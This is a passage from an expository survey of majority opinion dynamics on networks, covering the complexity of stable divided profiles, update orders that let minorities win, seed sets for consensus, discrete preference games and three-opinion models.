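These divided profiles exist even though simultaneous updating from random preferences almost always ends in unanimity on the same random graph. They may also be hard to find. Ferber and colleagues' method takes time proportional to *n*² to satisfy all but a chosen small share of the agents, but nobody has a fast method for satisfying everyone by a margin proportional to √*n*. When the required margin is close to the maximum, two solutions can differ on a few agents or on many, but never on a number in a certain intermediate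 range. Similar gaps often appear in problems with no known fast algorithm, though they do not prove that one is impossible.

### Why existence is hard to decide

Deciding whether an arbitrary network has a divided stable profile is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because checking a proposed profile takes polynomial time. Proving that it is NP-hard is more difficult.

Michael Gerber and Daniel Kobler introduced the problem in 1998 under the name "satisfactory partition". They proved that versions with weighted agents or weighted links are hard, but left the unweighted version open. Bazgan, Tuza and Vanderpooten settled it in a 2005 conference paper and published the journal version, *The satisfactory partition problem*, in 2006.

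In a 2018 paper on consensus, Auletta and colleagues proved the same theorem and presented it as the answer to an open question. They call a network plural if it has a divided stable profile, and they describe the problem as finding a split in which no single move can lower the number of cross links. As we have seen, this is the same as a satisfactory partition. They do not cite Bazgan, Tuza and Vanderpooten, who had proved the result 13 years earlier. Their proof is different and starts from logical formulas.

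Bazgan and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a network of *n* agents contains a clique, a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with at least *n*/2 members. This problem was already known to be NP-hard. The first of their proof's two steps turns it into a search for a stable profile with camps of equal size.

The construction adds two large groups, F and T, and links the agents so that any stable profile with equal camps puts F in one camp, T in the other and half of the *n* original agents in each. Every original agent is linked to everyone in T. It is also linked to everyone in F, minus one member for each original agent it is not linked to. An original agent in F's camp therefore loses one supporter for every link it lacks in the original network. Counting its neighbours in both camps shows that it is content only if at least *n*/2 − 1 of its original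 neighbours are in its own camp. That camp has only *n*/2 original agents, so each must be linked to all the others, which makes them a clique. Conversely, if the original network has a clique of that size, putting it in F's camp gives a stable profile.

The second step removes the requirement of equal camps by building a network that forces the camps to be equal. For a network of *n* agents, Bazgan and colleagues add two cliques of *n*/2 agents, link every added agent to every original one, and link each member of one clique to all but one member of the other. Suppose the two cliques are in opposite camps. Each added agent then has the same number of added neighbours in both camps, so whether it is content depends only on the original agents. Members of each clique need at least half of the original agents in their camp, so the original agents must split evenly. Each original agent also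 has the same number of added neighbours in both camps, so it is content exactly when it would have been without the additions. They show that a stable profile which divides the cliques forces the same even split.

The difficulty disappears if every agent needs one fewer neighbour in their own camp than majority rule requires. Stiebitz's theorem then guarantees a suitable split, and Bazgan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding one. At the other extreme, if every agent needs all of their neighbours in their own camp, a split exists only when the network is disconnected, which is easy to check.

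The networks in the proof contain agents with very many neighbours. If no agent has more than four, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by adding at most two links between agents with one or two neighbours and then looking for two separate loops. Bazgan and colleagues (2006) left open whether the problem is still NP-complete when the number of neighbours is capped at some larger constant.

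## Who wins: how the order of updates and the network decide

Many networks have several stable profiles, and the order of updates can decide which one the process reaches. On the star with five agents, all four leaves could adopt the centre's opinion, or the centre could adopt theirs. To see how much the order matters in general, we can fix the starting profile and ask how well one side could do if a planner who favoured it chose which agent updates next.

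### The best order for one side

Suppose the planner wants as many agents as possible to end at 1. Under one-at-a-time updating, no order does better than this one, which we can call the greedy order:

1. While any unhappy agent declares 0, let one such agent switch to 1.
2. When none is left, let unhappy agents who declare 1 switch to 0, one after another, until nobody is unhappy.

Bredereck and Elkind prove in *Manipulating Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks* (2017) that this order is the best possible, and they credit the idea to a 2013 paper by Flavio Chierichetti, Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren. In the first stage, an agent may switch to 1 because of neighbours who will go back to 0 in the second. Such premature switches cannot do harm, because an extra neighbour at 1 never makes 1 less attractive.

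The greedy order ends in a stable profile. In the second stage, agents switch only to 0, so no agent at 0 gains a neighbour at 1, and any agent content with 0 stays content.

Let P be the set of agents at 1 when the first stage ends. No order can bring an agent outside P to 1. If some order did, then when the first such agent switched, most of its neighbours declared 1, and all of those neighbours were in P. They also declared 1 at the end of the first stage, so the agent would have been unhappy then and the stage would not have ended.

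Finally, let S be the set of agents at 1 in a stable profile that some other order reaches. S lies in P, so all its members are at 1 when the second stage begins. Since the other profile is stable, S is cohesive, so its members all stay at 1 to the end.

Every agent who could end at 1 under some order ends at 1 under the greedy order. The greedy order therefore produces the largest possible number of 1s, and any other order that produces as many leads to the same profile. Each agent switches at most once in each stage, so some order always finishes within 2n switches.

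Swapping the two stages gives the best order for 0. Running both orders shows which agents' final preferences depend on the order. Take a row of six agents who declare 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Only the first two are unhappy. If the first moves, the process stops at 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and if the second moves, it stops at 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The other four agents keep their initial preferences in both cases. Shirzadi and colleagues report that the two extreme orders lead to the same final distribution of opinions, but this row and the star are both counterexamples.

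If the starting opinions are known, a computer can easily check whether opinion 1 can reach a majority or unanimity by running the greedy order. *Optimal majority dynamics for the diffusion of an opinion* (Auletta and Ferraioli, 2021) points out that the greedy order is not always the best when there are three or more opinions.

Reaching one particular stable profile is much harder than getting as many 1s as possible. Bredereck and Elkind prove that deciding whether some order of updates leads from a given start to a given stable profile is NP-complete. In their construction, the planner can convert only a limited number of agents before another part of the network turns to 0 and ends the opportunity, and the difficulty is in choosing which agents to convert. If no agent has more than two neighbours, the problem is easy, because two neighbouring agents can never both switch.

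### When a minority can win

A planner who chooses the starting profile as well as the order has more power. In *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks*, Auletta and colleagues ask on which networks such a planner can start with fewer than half of the agents at 1 and end with at least half there. They prove that it is possible on every network except these:

- networks with no links;
- networks with an odd number of agents, all linked to one another;
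- networks with an even number of agents, each linked to all the others or all but one of them;
- networks with an even number of agents, all but one of whom are linked to one another, while the remaining agent has at most two neighbours;
- networks with an even number of agents, n − 1 of whom have exactly n − 2 neighbours but are not all linked to one another, while the remaining agent has at most four neighbours.

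A minority opinion cannot take over a complete network because every agent sees nearly the whole population. If 101 agents are all linked to one another and 51 declare 0, each of those 51 sees 50 others at 0 and 50 at 1. None of them is unhappy, so 1 can never gain a supporter.

Removing a single link is enough to change this. Let the two agents who are no longer linked both start at 0, with 50 others at 1. Each of the two has 99 neighbours, 50 at 1 and 49 at 0, so each is unhappy. Once one of them switches, the 51 agents at 1 are all content and the 50 agents at 0 are all unhappy, so everyone ends at 1. A minority of 50 has won the whole network because one agent switched at the right time. No smaller minority could have won, because with 49 agents at 1, an agent at 0 who lacks a link sees at most 49 neighbours at 1 and at least 50 at 0.

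### The proof for an odd number of agents

The proof uses the bisection with the fewest links between its two sides. Let L be the larger side, with (n + 1)/2 agents, and R the smaller. An agent's surplus is the number of its neighbours on its own side minus the number on the other side.

Moving any agent from L to R gives another bisection, in which R is the larger side. The number of cross links changes by that agent's surplus, since its links inside L now cross and its former cross links no longer do. The original bisection had the fewest cross links, so the change cannot be negative. Every agent in L therefore has a surplus of at least zero.

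Suppose first that some agent v in L has a positive surplus. The planner starts v and all of R at 0 and the rest of L at 1, so (n − 1)/2 agents start at 1, one short of a majority. Most of v's neighbours are in L, so v is unhappy, and the planner lets it move first. Once v switches, all of L declares 1. L is cohesive because each member has at least half of their neighbours in L, so no member will ever switch, whatever the order of the remaining moves, and 1 keeps its majority.

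The other possibility is that everyone in L has a surplus of exactly zero. A small change to the bisection then usually provides the positive surplus that the argument needs:

- If nobody in R has a negative surplus, move an agent from L to R, choosing one that has a neighbour in R. That neighbour's surplus rises by two, and R is now the larger side. (If no links cross, nobody in L has any links, so R contains all of them and any agent from L will do.)
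- If some agent r in R has a negative surplus, it must be linked to everyone in L, because exchanging it with an agent it was not linked to would reduce the cross links. Counting its links shows that it is in fact linked to everyone in the network. If L contains two agents who are not linked to each other, exchange one of them for r. The other gains a neighbour on its own side and loses none, so its surplus becomes two.

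In the only remaining case, r exists and the members of L are all linked to each other. The same counting then shows that the whole network is complete, so it is one of the exceptions.

For example, in a row of five agents, the bisection with the fewest cross links puts the first three agents in L and the last two in R, with one link between the sides. The surpluses in L are 1, 2 and 0. If we choose the second agent as v, the starting profile is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The second agent has both neighbours at 1, so it switches, giving 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each end agent now agrees with its only neighbour, the second agent agrees with both neighbours, and the third and fourth are tied, so the profile is stable with three of the five agents at 1.

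Here the planner has to act quickly, because the first and third agents are unhappy too. If either of them moves first, all five agents end at 0. If each mover is picked at random from the unhappy agents, 1 wins with probability 1/3 and otherwise disappears.

Choosing the first agent as v works better. The starting profile is then 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, in which only the first agent is unhappy. It switches, and the process stops at 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 without any help from the planner.

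### Even numbers and smaller minorities

With an even number of agents, the two sides of a bisection are equal, so moving one agent no longer gives another bisection, and two agents must be exchanged instead. This allows two linked agents on opposite sides to each have one more neighbour across the divide than on their own side. Auletta and colleagues need many more cases to deal with such pairs, and in some of them the planner must choose the first two moves instead of one. Two chosen moves are always enough to ensure that at least half of the agents end at 1, whatever the order of the remaining moves.

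The method is also fast, because it needs only a bisection that no exchange of two agents improves, apart from a few special structures that the algorithm detects and repairs. Making improving exchanges until none is left produces such a bisection in polynomial time, whereas the best bisection could be hard to find.

The theorem guarantees less than its title may suggest. The minority it constructs is as large as a minority can be (50 agents out of 101, or 49 out of 100), and the final majority may be just as narrow. But the theorem covers almost every network, including expanders, which have no bottlenecks between large groups and on which an initial majority usually wins if preferences start at random.

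On some networks a far smaller minority can win. On a star, for example, the single agent at the centre can. Auletta and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share between an eighth and a quarter, it is NP-hard to decide whether a minority no larger than that share can end with at least half of the agents on a given network.

The proof translates a version of 3SAT in which each variable appears twice as itself and twice negated. Each variable becomes a group of 25 agents, and the limit on the minority's size allows only two initial supporters of 1 per group. These two can establish 1 in the group only if one is a certain central agent and the other stands for either "x" or "not x", in which case 17 of the 25 agents can end at 1.

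Each clause has an agent with five neighbours. Two of them start at 1, and the other three represent the clause's terms. The clause agent switches to 1 only if at least three neighbours are at 1, so at least one term must be true. Extra agents adjust the total so that 1 reaches half of the network only if every clause agent switches.

Once the starting profile is known, the greedy order quickly determines who can win, so the difficulty must come from choosing that profile. The paper leaves open what happens for minorities between a quarter and just under a half.

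### Converting everyone

A planner may want unanimity instead of a majority. In their 2018 paper on consensus, Auletta and colleagues prove that on every connected network, some set of seeds (agents who start at 1) containing half the agents, rounded up, can convert all the others if they update in the right order.

Only the first stage of the greedy order matters here, because it either brings every agent to 1 or leaves some at 0 whom no order can bring to 1. The answer is therefore the same in a model where agents who switch to 1 never switch back. Chang and Lyuu (2009), in *On irreversible dynamic monopolies in general graphs*, had already proved for that model that half of the agents are enough as seeds on any connected network. The 2018 paper does not cite them and presents the result as its main technical achievement. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the seeds.

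The proof is short if every agent has an odd number of neighbours. We first let all the agents behave as contrarians, each switching whenever most of its neighbours agree with it, until they settle, as we saw they always do. Each agent then disagrees with at least half of its neighbours, and therefore with more than half, because it has an odd number of them. Now we start the smaller camp at 1, as seeds, and everyone else at 0. Every agent at 0 is unhappy because most of its neighbours are seeds, and it stays unhappy as others switch to 1. Letting these agents switch one after another converts the whole network.

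Agents with an even number of neighbours can be tied. In a triangle, for example, contrarians settle with one agent against the other two. If that one agent is the seed, each of the others has one neighbour at 1 and one at 0, and neither will move first, so the triangle needs two seeds.

Auletta and colleagues' algorithm starts with an arbitrary bisection and exchanges agents between the two sides to increase the number of links between them. This can leave groups like the pair in the triangle, whose members are all tied and have no links to anyone else on their own side. The algorithm removes these groups with further exchanges or converts them by placing a seed in each. It takes at most n⁴/2 rounds, a bound that is polynomial but very large for a big network.

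On some networks, the planner must seed at least half of the agents. On a ring, for example, two neighbouring agents who both start at 0 keep each other at 0, so at least one of every two neighbours must be a seed. If the network is not connected, the planner may need to seed more than half. Two separate triangles, for instance, need four seeds out of six agents.

If a link joins the two triangles, three seeds, half of the agents, are enough if they are in the right places. Call the agents a, b, c and d, e, f, with the extra link between c and d. If the seeds are a, b and c, the profile is stable, so nobody else switches. If they are a, c and e, the planner can convert everyone, starting with b, who has both neighbours at 1, then d, who has two of three, and finally f.

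Many networks need far fewer seeds. *On dynamic monopolies of graphs* (2012) shows that a connected network needs at most one more seed than the number of links in its largest matching, which is the largest set of links with no agents in common. All the links of a star meet at the centre, so its largest matching has one link. For a star with a thousand leaves, the limit is therefore two seeds, compared with 501 from the general theorem, though the star actually needs only one.

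Another question is how many steps the conversion takes if all the agents ready to switch to 1 do so together. Auletta and Ferraioli (2020), in *On the complexity of reasoning about opinion diffusion under majority dynamics*, prove that half of the agents can convert everyone in at most

min(⌊n/2⌋, e + 1)

steps, where e is the number of agents with an even number of neighbours. If there are no such agents, one step is enough, as in the short proof above. If 20 agents out of 1,000 have an even number of neighbours, the limit is 21 steps.

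### Fewer than half

When the planner has fewer seeds than half of the agents, whether unanimity is possible depends on the network. Auletta and colleagues prove that, for every fixed share of agents below one half, it is NP-hard to find seeds within that share that can convert everyone, or to establish that none exist.

The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether a network has a set of at most *k* agents that includes at least one end of every link. This problem is NP-hard even if every agent has exactly three neighbours. To turn it into a question about conversion, the proof gives each agent two extra neighbours who have no other links. Each original agent then has five neighbours and switches to 1 only when at least three of them are at 1.

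If the seeds form a vertex cover, every other original agent has all three of its original neighbours among the seeds, so it can switch, and the extra agents follow. If two linked original agents and their extra neighbours all start at 0, whichever of the two switched first would have at most two neighbours at 1, so neither ever switches. Seeding an extra agent is never better than seeding the original agent it is attached to. The network therefore has a converting set of at most *k* seeds exactly when the original one has a vertex cover of at most *k* agents. Adding further agents adjusts the share of seeds to any value below one half.

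The same paper proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether some minority of a given size can grow to slightly more than double that size. The smallest converting set is also hard to approximate. Chang and Lyuu show that, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a converting set within a factor of (½ − ε) ln n of the smallest, for any fixed ε > 0.

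Auletta and Ferraioli show that these problems become easier on networks that resemble trees. An algorithm by Bredereck and Elkind for a related problem on networks without loops suggests why. Under the greedy order, an agent has only five possible histories: it can stay at 0, stay at 1, switch once in either direction, or switch from 0 to 1 and back. Without loops, each branch of the network affects the rest only through the agent where it is attached. A computer can therefore work inward from the outer ends, recording the best result in each branch for every combination of histories at the point of attachment, without listing every possible profile.

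### When everyone updates at once

Under simultaneous updating, the planner cannot choose the order, and 1 never spreads to agents that the greedy order could not reach. An agent switches to 1 only if most of its neighbours hold 1, so no agent outside the set P can be the first outside it to switch, even if many agents move together. Seeds that convert everyone under simultaneous updating therefore also do so under the greedy order.

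The reverse is false. A row of five agents at 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes unanimous at 1 if the three agents at 0 update one after another. If all five update at once, every agent switches preference at every step, forever. The same happens in a star when the centre disagrees with all the other agents, so the star is not an example of a few agents taking over a large network when everyone updates at once.

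Berger, in *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size* (2001), proved that for every number n, there is a network with more than n agents in which 18 seeds convert everybody. The network consists of the 18 seeds, one other special agent, and further agents that can be copied as often as desired. Copies of the same agent always behave alike, and in this network the number of copies never changes which preference has the majority around any agent. The whole network is at 1 by round 20, regardless of its size.

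Fifteen of the 18 seeds switch to 0 in the first round and return to 1 in the second. By then all the seeds are at 1 again, and some other agents have joined them. Since extra supporters never make 1 less attractive, the agents at 1 in any round are all at 1 again two rounds later. An agent that declares 1 in two successive rounds therefore keeps it permanently. At first only three agents do so. Once at least half of an agent's neighbours are permanently at 1, it joins them within two rounds, and the permanent group eventually covers the whole network.

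The result holds however agents treat ties, although Berger needs 36 seeds to cover every tie rule. The network must be finite, because no finite set of seeds can convert an infinite one. The result can also fail under a stricter threshold. If agents adopt 1 only when more than three quarters of their neighbours declare it, and otherwise adopt 0, then *k* seeds can convert only networks with fewer than *k*² agents. A network of a million agents would need more than 1,000 seeds.

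For thresholds just above one half, up to about 50.1%, 486 seeds can convert some networks of more than a million agents. Berger left open whether a constant number of seeds could be enough at any threshold above one half.

Converting everyone quickly also takes more seeds. Shirzadi and colleagues cite David Peleg's proof that doing so in one or two simultaneous rounds requires a number of seeds at least proportional to √n. They also cite a theorem by Zehmakan that, on regular networks whose links are spread very evenly, a minority smaller than half by a fixed share of the agents disappears within fewer than order log n rounds. Small groups can take over under simultaneous updating only if the network has a structure they can exploit, and Berger built such a network.

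### What the planner has to control

The results on one-at-a-time updating assume a planner who knows every link, sets each agent's first declaration and decides who moves next. The choice of who moves next can matter a great deal. In the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, all five agents are unhappy, including the two seeds. If each mover is picked at random from the unhappy agents, everyone ends up at 1 with probability 7/15 and at 0 with probability 1/5, and both preferences survive with probability 1/3.

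A planner does not need to control the order of updates if the seeds form a cohesive set. None of the seeds will switch, and each agent that joins them keeps a majority of neighbours at 1. Only switches from 0 to 1 can occur, so every order leads to the same profile. In the row of five, the three middle agents form a cohesive set and convert both ends in any order. No two agents can guarantee unanimity, so a planner who cannot control the order needs three seeds instead of two.

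Bredereck and Elkind suggest that the operator of an online network might be able to change the order in which people respond by delaying some updates, because it decides when users see one another's posts. They do not claim that any platform does this to promote an opinion. They also consider a planner who pays agents to change their declarations, or who removes links, and show that finding the cheapest way to reach a target is NP-complete in both cases.

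They regard this difficulty as a partial defence against manipulation, but it is a weak one because NP-hardness concerns finding the exact optimum on worst-case networks. A planner working with a particular network may need only a reasonably good set of seeds, and the hardness results do not show how hard such a set is to find on a typical friendship network.

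## Private beliefs and the option of not choosing

The basic model does not keep an agent's first preference after the agent switches. But people often go along with their friends while privately disagreeing, and some take no side. The model can include both behaviors, and each changes which disagreements last and which preference can win.

### Public declarations and private beliefs

In a discrete preference game, each agent has a fixed private belief, 0 or 1, and makes a public declaration that may differ from it. *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination* (Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren, 2013) starts from a standard example in game theory, a couple who want to see different films but also want to go together. Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre independently arrived at the same model in *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013), which studies how quickly agents reach an equilibrium.

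An agent pays for contradicting its belief and for each neighbour it disagrees with:

cost = α × (1 if it declares against its belief, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (number of neighbours declaring the other preference).

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the belief. Suppose *s* neighbours declare what the agent believes and *t* declare the opposite. Declaring its belief costs the agent (1 − α)*t*, and declaring the opposite costs α + (1 − α)*s*. It therefore gives way to its neighbours when

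*t* − *s* > α/(1 − α).

If α is positive but below one half, the right-hand side is between 0 and 1, so any majority against the belief is enough to override it. Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2016) point out in *Discrete Preference Games in Heterogeneous Social Networks* that this is majority dynamics with the belief as tie-breaker. Mohan and Prałat (2024) use the same rule in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs* for agents whose belief is a private clue about which option is correct.

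A tied agent now declares what it believes, whereas under the earlier rule it kept its current declaration. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 is therefore stable only if the two middle agents believe what they declare. If the second agent believes 1, it switches to 1, and the first agent then follows.

A heavier belief takes more neighbours to overcome. With α = 0.9, an agent gives way only if the neighbours against its belief outnumber those for it by at least ten, so an agent with nine neighbours never does.

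Updating one at a time still stops. Let

φ = α × (number of agents declaring against their beliefs) + (1 − α) × (disagreement count).

When one agent switches, φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost, so φ falls with every switch and the process can't return to an earlier profile. *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2026) notes that the same argument works for any number of opinions, as long as the distance between two opinions is the same in both directions.

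### How far stable outcomes fall short of the best one

Economists often judge a profile by its social cost, the sum of all the agents' costs. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any profile. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

The price of anarchy has no upper limit here. Suppose two friends both believe 0 but declare 1, with α = 0.4. Each has a cost of 0.4, which would rise to 0.6 if only that friend switched to 0, so neither switches. If both declared 0, their total cost would be zero, so the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the lowest possible cost is infinite. Chierichetti and colleagues construct a similar group for every α below 1 and compare the result to a superstition that everyone professes and nobody dares to reject.

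The two friends could escape by switching together, but a single sincere believer can prevent this. Suppose 100 agents are all linked to one another, 99 believe 0 and one believes 1, again with α = 0.4. If everyone declares 1, the agent who believes 1 has no reason to switch. If any group of the others switches to 0, each member's cost falls by 0.4 because they now declare what they believe, but rises by at least 0.6 because they now disagree with that agent. The social cost when everyone declares 1 is 99 times the social cost when everyone declares 0.

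The infinite ratio overstates how bad the equilibrium is, because it comes from dividing by zero. In *Robustness in Discrete Preference Games*, Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2017) count agreements instead, so that an agent earns α for declaring its belief and 1 − α for each neighbour who agrees with it. The equilibria are the same, but the best total payoff is now at most twice the total in any equilibrium, because the payoffs from an agent's two options always add up to the most it could ever earn, and the better option gives it at least half of that. In the example of the two friends, each gets 0.6 in the bad equilibrium, when the most they could get is 1.

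The price of stability is at most 2, even when measured by cost. Each disagreeing link counts twice in the social cost, once for each end, but only once in φ. The profile with the lowest φ therefore has a social cost of at most twice the minimum, and that profile is an equilibrium.

For two options, Chierichetti and colleagues found that the exact value is 1 if α is at most 1/2, and (2(1 − α)/α) · ⌈α/(1 − α) − 1⌉ otherwise.

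| Belief weight α | Majority needed to overcome a belief | Largest possible price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.78 |

An example with two linked agents who hold opposite beliefs shows where the loss comes from when α = 0.6. If both are honest, each incurs a penalty of 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If one gave way, the total would be 0.6, but that agent would bear all of it, so neither gives way.

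An agent keeps to its belief to the others' detriment when the majority against that belief is strictly between half of α/(1 − α) and α/(1 − α). For α = 2/3 these limits are 1 and 2. Majorities are whole numbers, so none falls between them, and the price of stability drops back to 1. This means only that some best profile is stable, and the process may still stop at a much worse one.

### When the declared majority is not the majority of beliefs

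If everyone starts by declaring their belief and agents then update one at a time, the final majority declaration may differ from the majority belief. We have seen that under plain majority rule, almost every network has a starting profile from which this can happen. One might expect agents with stronger beliefs to prevent it.

Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retention in Heterogeneous Majority Dynamics*, give each agent its own stubbornness *a*, the largest majority it can withstand against its belief. This equals α/(1 − α) rounded down. They assume that the number of agents *n* is odd, and they call an agent with *d* neighbours stubborn if *a* is at least *d* or at least *n* − *d* − 1.

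An agent with at most *a* neighbours can never face a majority larger than *a*. The margin against an agent is also small if it is linked to nearly everyone and belongs to the majority. At most (*n* − 1)/2 agents then believe the opposite, so if the agent has *d* neighbours, the margin against it is at most *n* − 1 − *d*. With 101 agents and *a* = 9, an agent is stubborn if it has at most 9 neighbours or at least 91.

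If everyone is stubborn, nobody in the majority ever switches. But Auletta and colleagues prove that if even one agent is not stubborn, the minority can win under some assignment of beliefs. In the example, a single agent with between 10 and 90 neighbours is enough. This agent switches first, and the new majority then survives whatever the order of moves.

Strong beliefs make the minority harder to sway too, so they don't protect the majority. We saw that 1 wins with probability 1/3 in the row of five that starts at 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, under plain majority rule with movers picked at random. If α = 0.6, agents switch only when faced with a majority of two, so the end agents never move. Only the second and third agents are unhappy. If the second moves first, the row stops at 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and if the third does, it stops at 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The minority's chance of winning therefore rises from 1/3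 to 1/2.

As before, the theorem concerns a minority only one agent short of a majority. Deciding whether a minority can win is NP-hard when its size is capped at any fixed share of the agents between about 7% and 50%. This problem includes the agents' stubbornness, so the result does not settle the corresponding question for plain majority rule.

In the *Robustness* paper, Auletta and colleagues ask whether these reversals depend on details of the updating rule. They first let agents switch when both options cost them the same, which can happen when a belief counts exactly as much as one neighbour. The majority of beliefs is then safe only on these networks:

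- networks with no links and complete networks;
- networks with an even number of agents, of whom one has no links and the rest are all linked to one another;
- networks with an even number of agents, each linked to all the others or all but one.

On every other network, some minority can end with at least half of the declarations.

They then tested simultaneous updating on 740,864 random networks of 7 to 99 agents, leaving out the known exceptions. For each network they tried many starting profiles based on a bisection with few cross links. They found a winning minority on every network when a random set of agents updated in each round, and on all but 569 when all agents updated together. Those 569 networks were mostly small and dense, and on 504 of them the process had not settled after 100 rounds. Results were similar when links had different weights. The tests looked for at least one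 starting profile that worked on each network, so they don't measure how often a minority wins when nobody has arranged the beliefs.

### Pressure that grows over time

A hiring panel has to agree on a candidate before its meeting ends, and disagreement becomes more awkward as the deadline approaches. In *Social Pressure in Opinion Games*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2017) model this by multiplying the penalty for disagreeing with neighbours by a pressure factor that never falls and usually rises. Their model allows any number of options.

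The threshold for pressure is the cost of abandoning a belief divided by the basic cost of disagreeing with one neighbour. Pressure above this threshold corresponds to a belief weight below one half. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that agents on a complete network who update one at a time become unanimous within *n* − 1 + *k* steps, where *k* is the first step at which the pressure exceeds the threshold. A panel of ten whose pressure first exceeds it at step 20 therefore becomes unanimous within 29 steps.

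This limit is exact if all ten start with different candidates. Nobody moves until the pressure passes the threshold. The first mover then gives some candidate a second supporter, and every later mover joins that candidate, so the winner depends on who moves first and which candidate they choose.

The analysis also covers agents who make mistakes, choosing the worse option with a probability that shrinks as its extra cost grows. With two options and enough pressure, such agents still reach unanimity on a complete network in an average of at most *n*³ + *k* steps.

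On some other networks, no amount of pressure guarantees agreement. For example, the two triangles joined by one link stay divided if everyone in one triangle believes 0 and everyone in the other believes 1. An agent at either end of the joining link disagrees with one neighbor but would disagree with two if it switched, so more pressure gives it more reason not to switch.

Once the pressure passes the threshold, beliefs can only decide ties, and further increases have no effect. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that a permanent split is possible exactly when the agents can form two or more groups in which everyone has at least as many neighbours in their own group as in any other. With two groups, such a division is called an internal partition. Bazgan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete, although Ferraioli and Ventre later described the difficulty of this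 problem as open.

Pressure has a different effect when opinions can take intermediate values. In *Increasing Peer Pressure on any Connected Graph Leads to Consensus* (2017), pressure that grows without limit brings everyone to a weighted average of their beliefs. If all beliefs had equal weight, the two triangles would meet at one half. Agents limited to 0 and 1 cannot move gradually towards the other side.

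### A third opinion

Agents with a third option, N, can avoid choosing between 0 and 1. *Maximizing the Spread of an Opinion when Tertium Datur Est* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2019) treats N as an opinion like the others, such as support for a new party. An agent adopts the most common opinion among its neighbours, keeping its own if that is tied for most common. If the other two opinions are tied and its own is less common, it may adopt either.

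Each switch still increases the number of agreeing links, so the process stops after at most as many switches as there are links. When there are only two opinions, the greedy order is always best for 1, but here it sometimes isn't. A network of seven agents is enough to show this.

| Agent | Starts at | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | b, c, e |
| b | 1 | a, c, e |
| c | N | a, b, d |
| d | 0 | c, e, g |
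| e | 0 | a, b, d, f |
| f | 0 | e |
| g | N | d |

At the start, c is the only agent that wants to switch to 1, so the greedy order must move it first. Agent d then has one neighbour at each opinion and stays at 0. Agent e remains tied between two neighbours at 0 and two at 1. Only g is still unhappy, and it switches to 0. The process ends with three agents at 1 and four at 0.

A planner who moves d first does much better. Two of d's three neighbours are at N, so it switches to N. Agent e now has two neighbours at 1 and one at 0, so it switches to 1, and f follows. Next, c switches to 1. This gives d two neighbours at 1, so d switches to 1 and g follows d, which leaves all seven agents at 1.

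The detour works because it divides the opponents of 1. Agent e only needed fewer neighbors supporting 0, not more supporting 1. Auletta and colleagues build arbitrarily large networks in which the best order converts every agent to the target opinion, while the greedy order leaves only three agents holding it. In other networks they build, the number of times one agent must switch grows with the size of the network, whereas with two opinions, two switches per agent are always enough.

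They also prove that finding the best order is NP-hard. With two opinions, an unhappy agent can switch only to the other one, so the planner decides only when it switches, but with three, the planner may also be able to choose which opinion it adopts. In the proof, the agent for each logical variable starts at N with nine neighbours at N, ten at 1 and ten at 0. It has to leave N, and switching to 1 or 0 makes the variable true or false. The rest of the network turns to 1 in the right places only if exactly one variable in each clause is true.

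Even deciding whether everyone can end at 1 is NP-complete if agents may switch twice or more, though it is easy if each may switch only once. Auletta and Ferraioli (2021) show that the problem stays hard whatever share of the agents starts at the target opinion.

These are worst cases, but the greedy order did well on real networks. Auletta and colleagues took 15 datasets from sites including Facebook, YouTube and the music service Deezer, and gave the target opinion to the 5% of users with the most links. It spread furthest when the other users were evenly divided between the two remaining opinions. On the full Facebook network it reached 74% of users, compared with about 39% when all its opponents held the same opinion. Among Deezer users in Romania, the figures were 83% and about 0.5%. The starting opinions and the greedy order both favoured the target, and each figure is an average of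 only three runs, so the results are more useful for showing the effect of a divided opposition than for predicting how far an opinion would spread.

### Switching only to a majority opinion

*Maximizing the Spread of an Opinion in Few Steps* (Bredereck, Jacobs and Kellerhals, 2020) uses a stricter rule, under which an agent switches only if more than half of its neighbours agree on one other opinion. The two rules are identical for two opinions but not for three. In the network of seven, e never has more than two of its four neighbours at 1 unless it has already switched, so under the stricter rule every order ends with just three agents at 1.

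Dividing the opposition can still help the target opinion survive. A supporter whose opponents are split between 0 and N has no majority to follow, so it stays at 1. In the slow networks that Bredereck and colleagues construct, 1 cannot spread, and the planner can save existing supporters only by keeping each one's neighbours divided.

A stable profile can always be reached from the start in at most *n* switches. Reaching the best one for a chosen opinion can take on the order of *n*² switches, compared with at most 2*n* when there are two opinions. Even on a network without loops, one agent may have to switch a number of times proportional to *n*. The 2019 paper gives an algorithm that finds the best order on tree-like networks in polynomial time, but it requires fixed limits on the number of neighbours and switches per agent, so it does not cover every network without loops. Whether a fast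 method exists for all such networks remains open.

Finding the best order is NP-hard under the stricter rule too, even if no agent has more than three neighbours. Finding an order that leaves even one agent at the target opinion is also NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best.

### Neutrality and silence

In these theorems, an agent at N puts as much pressure on its neighbours as an agent at 0 or 1. This assumption fits a third party, or a group that expects its members to stay neutral and disapproves of those who take sides, but not someone who is halfway between the two camps or who says nothing.

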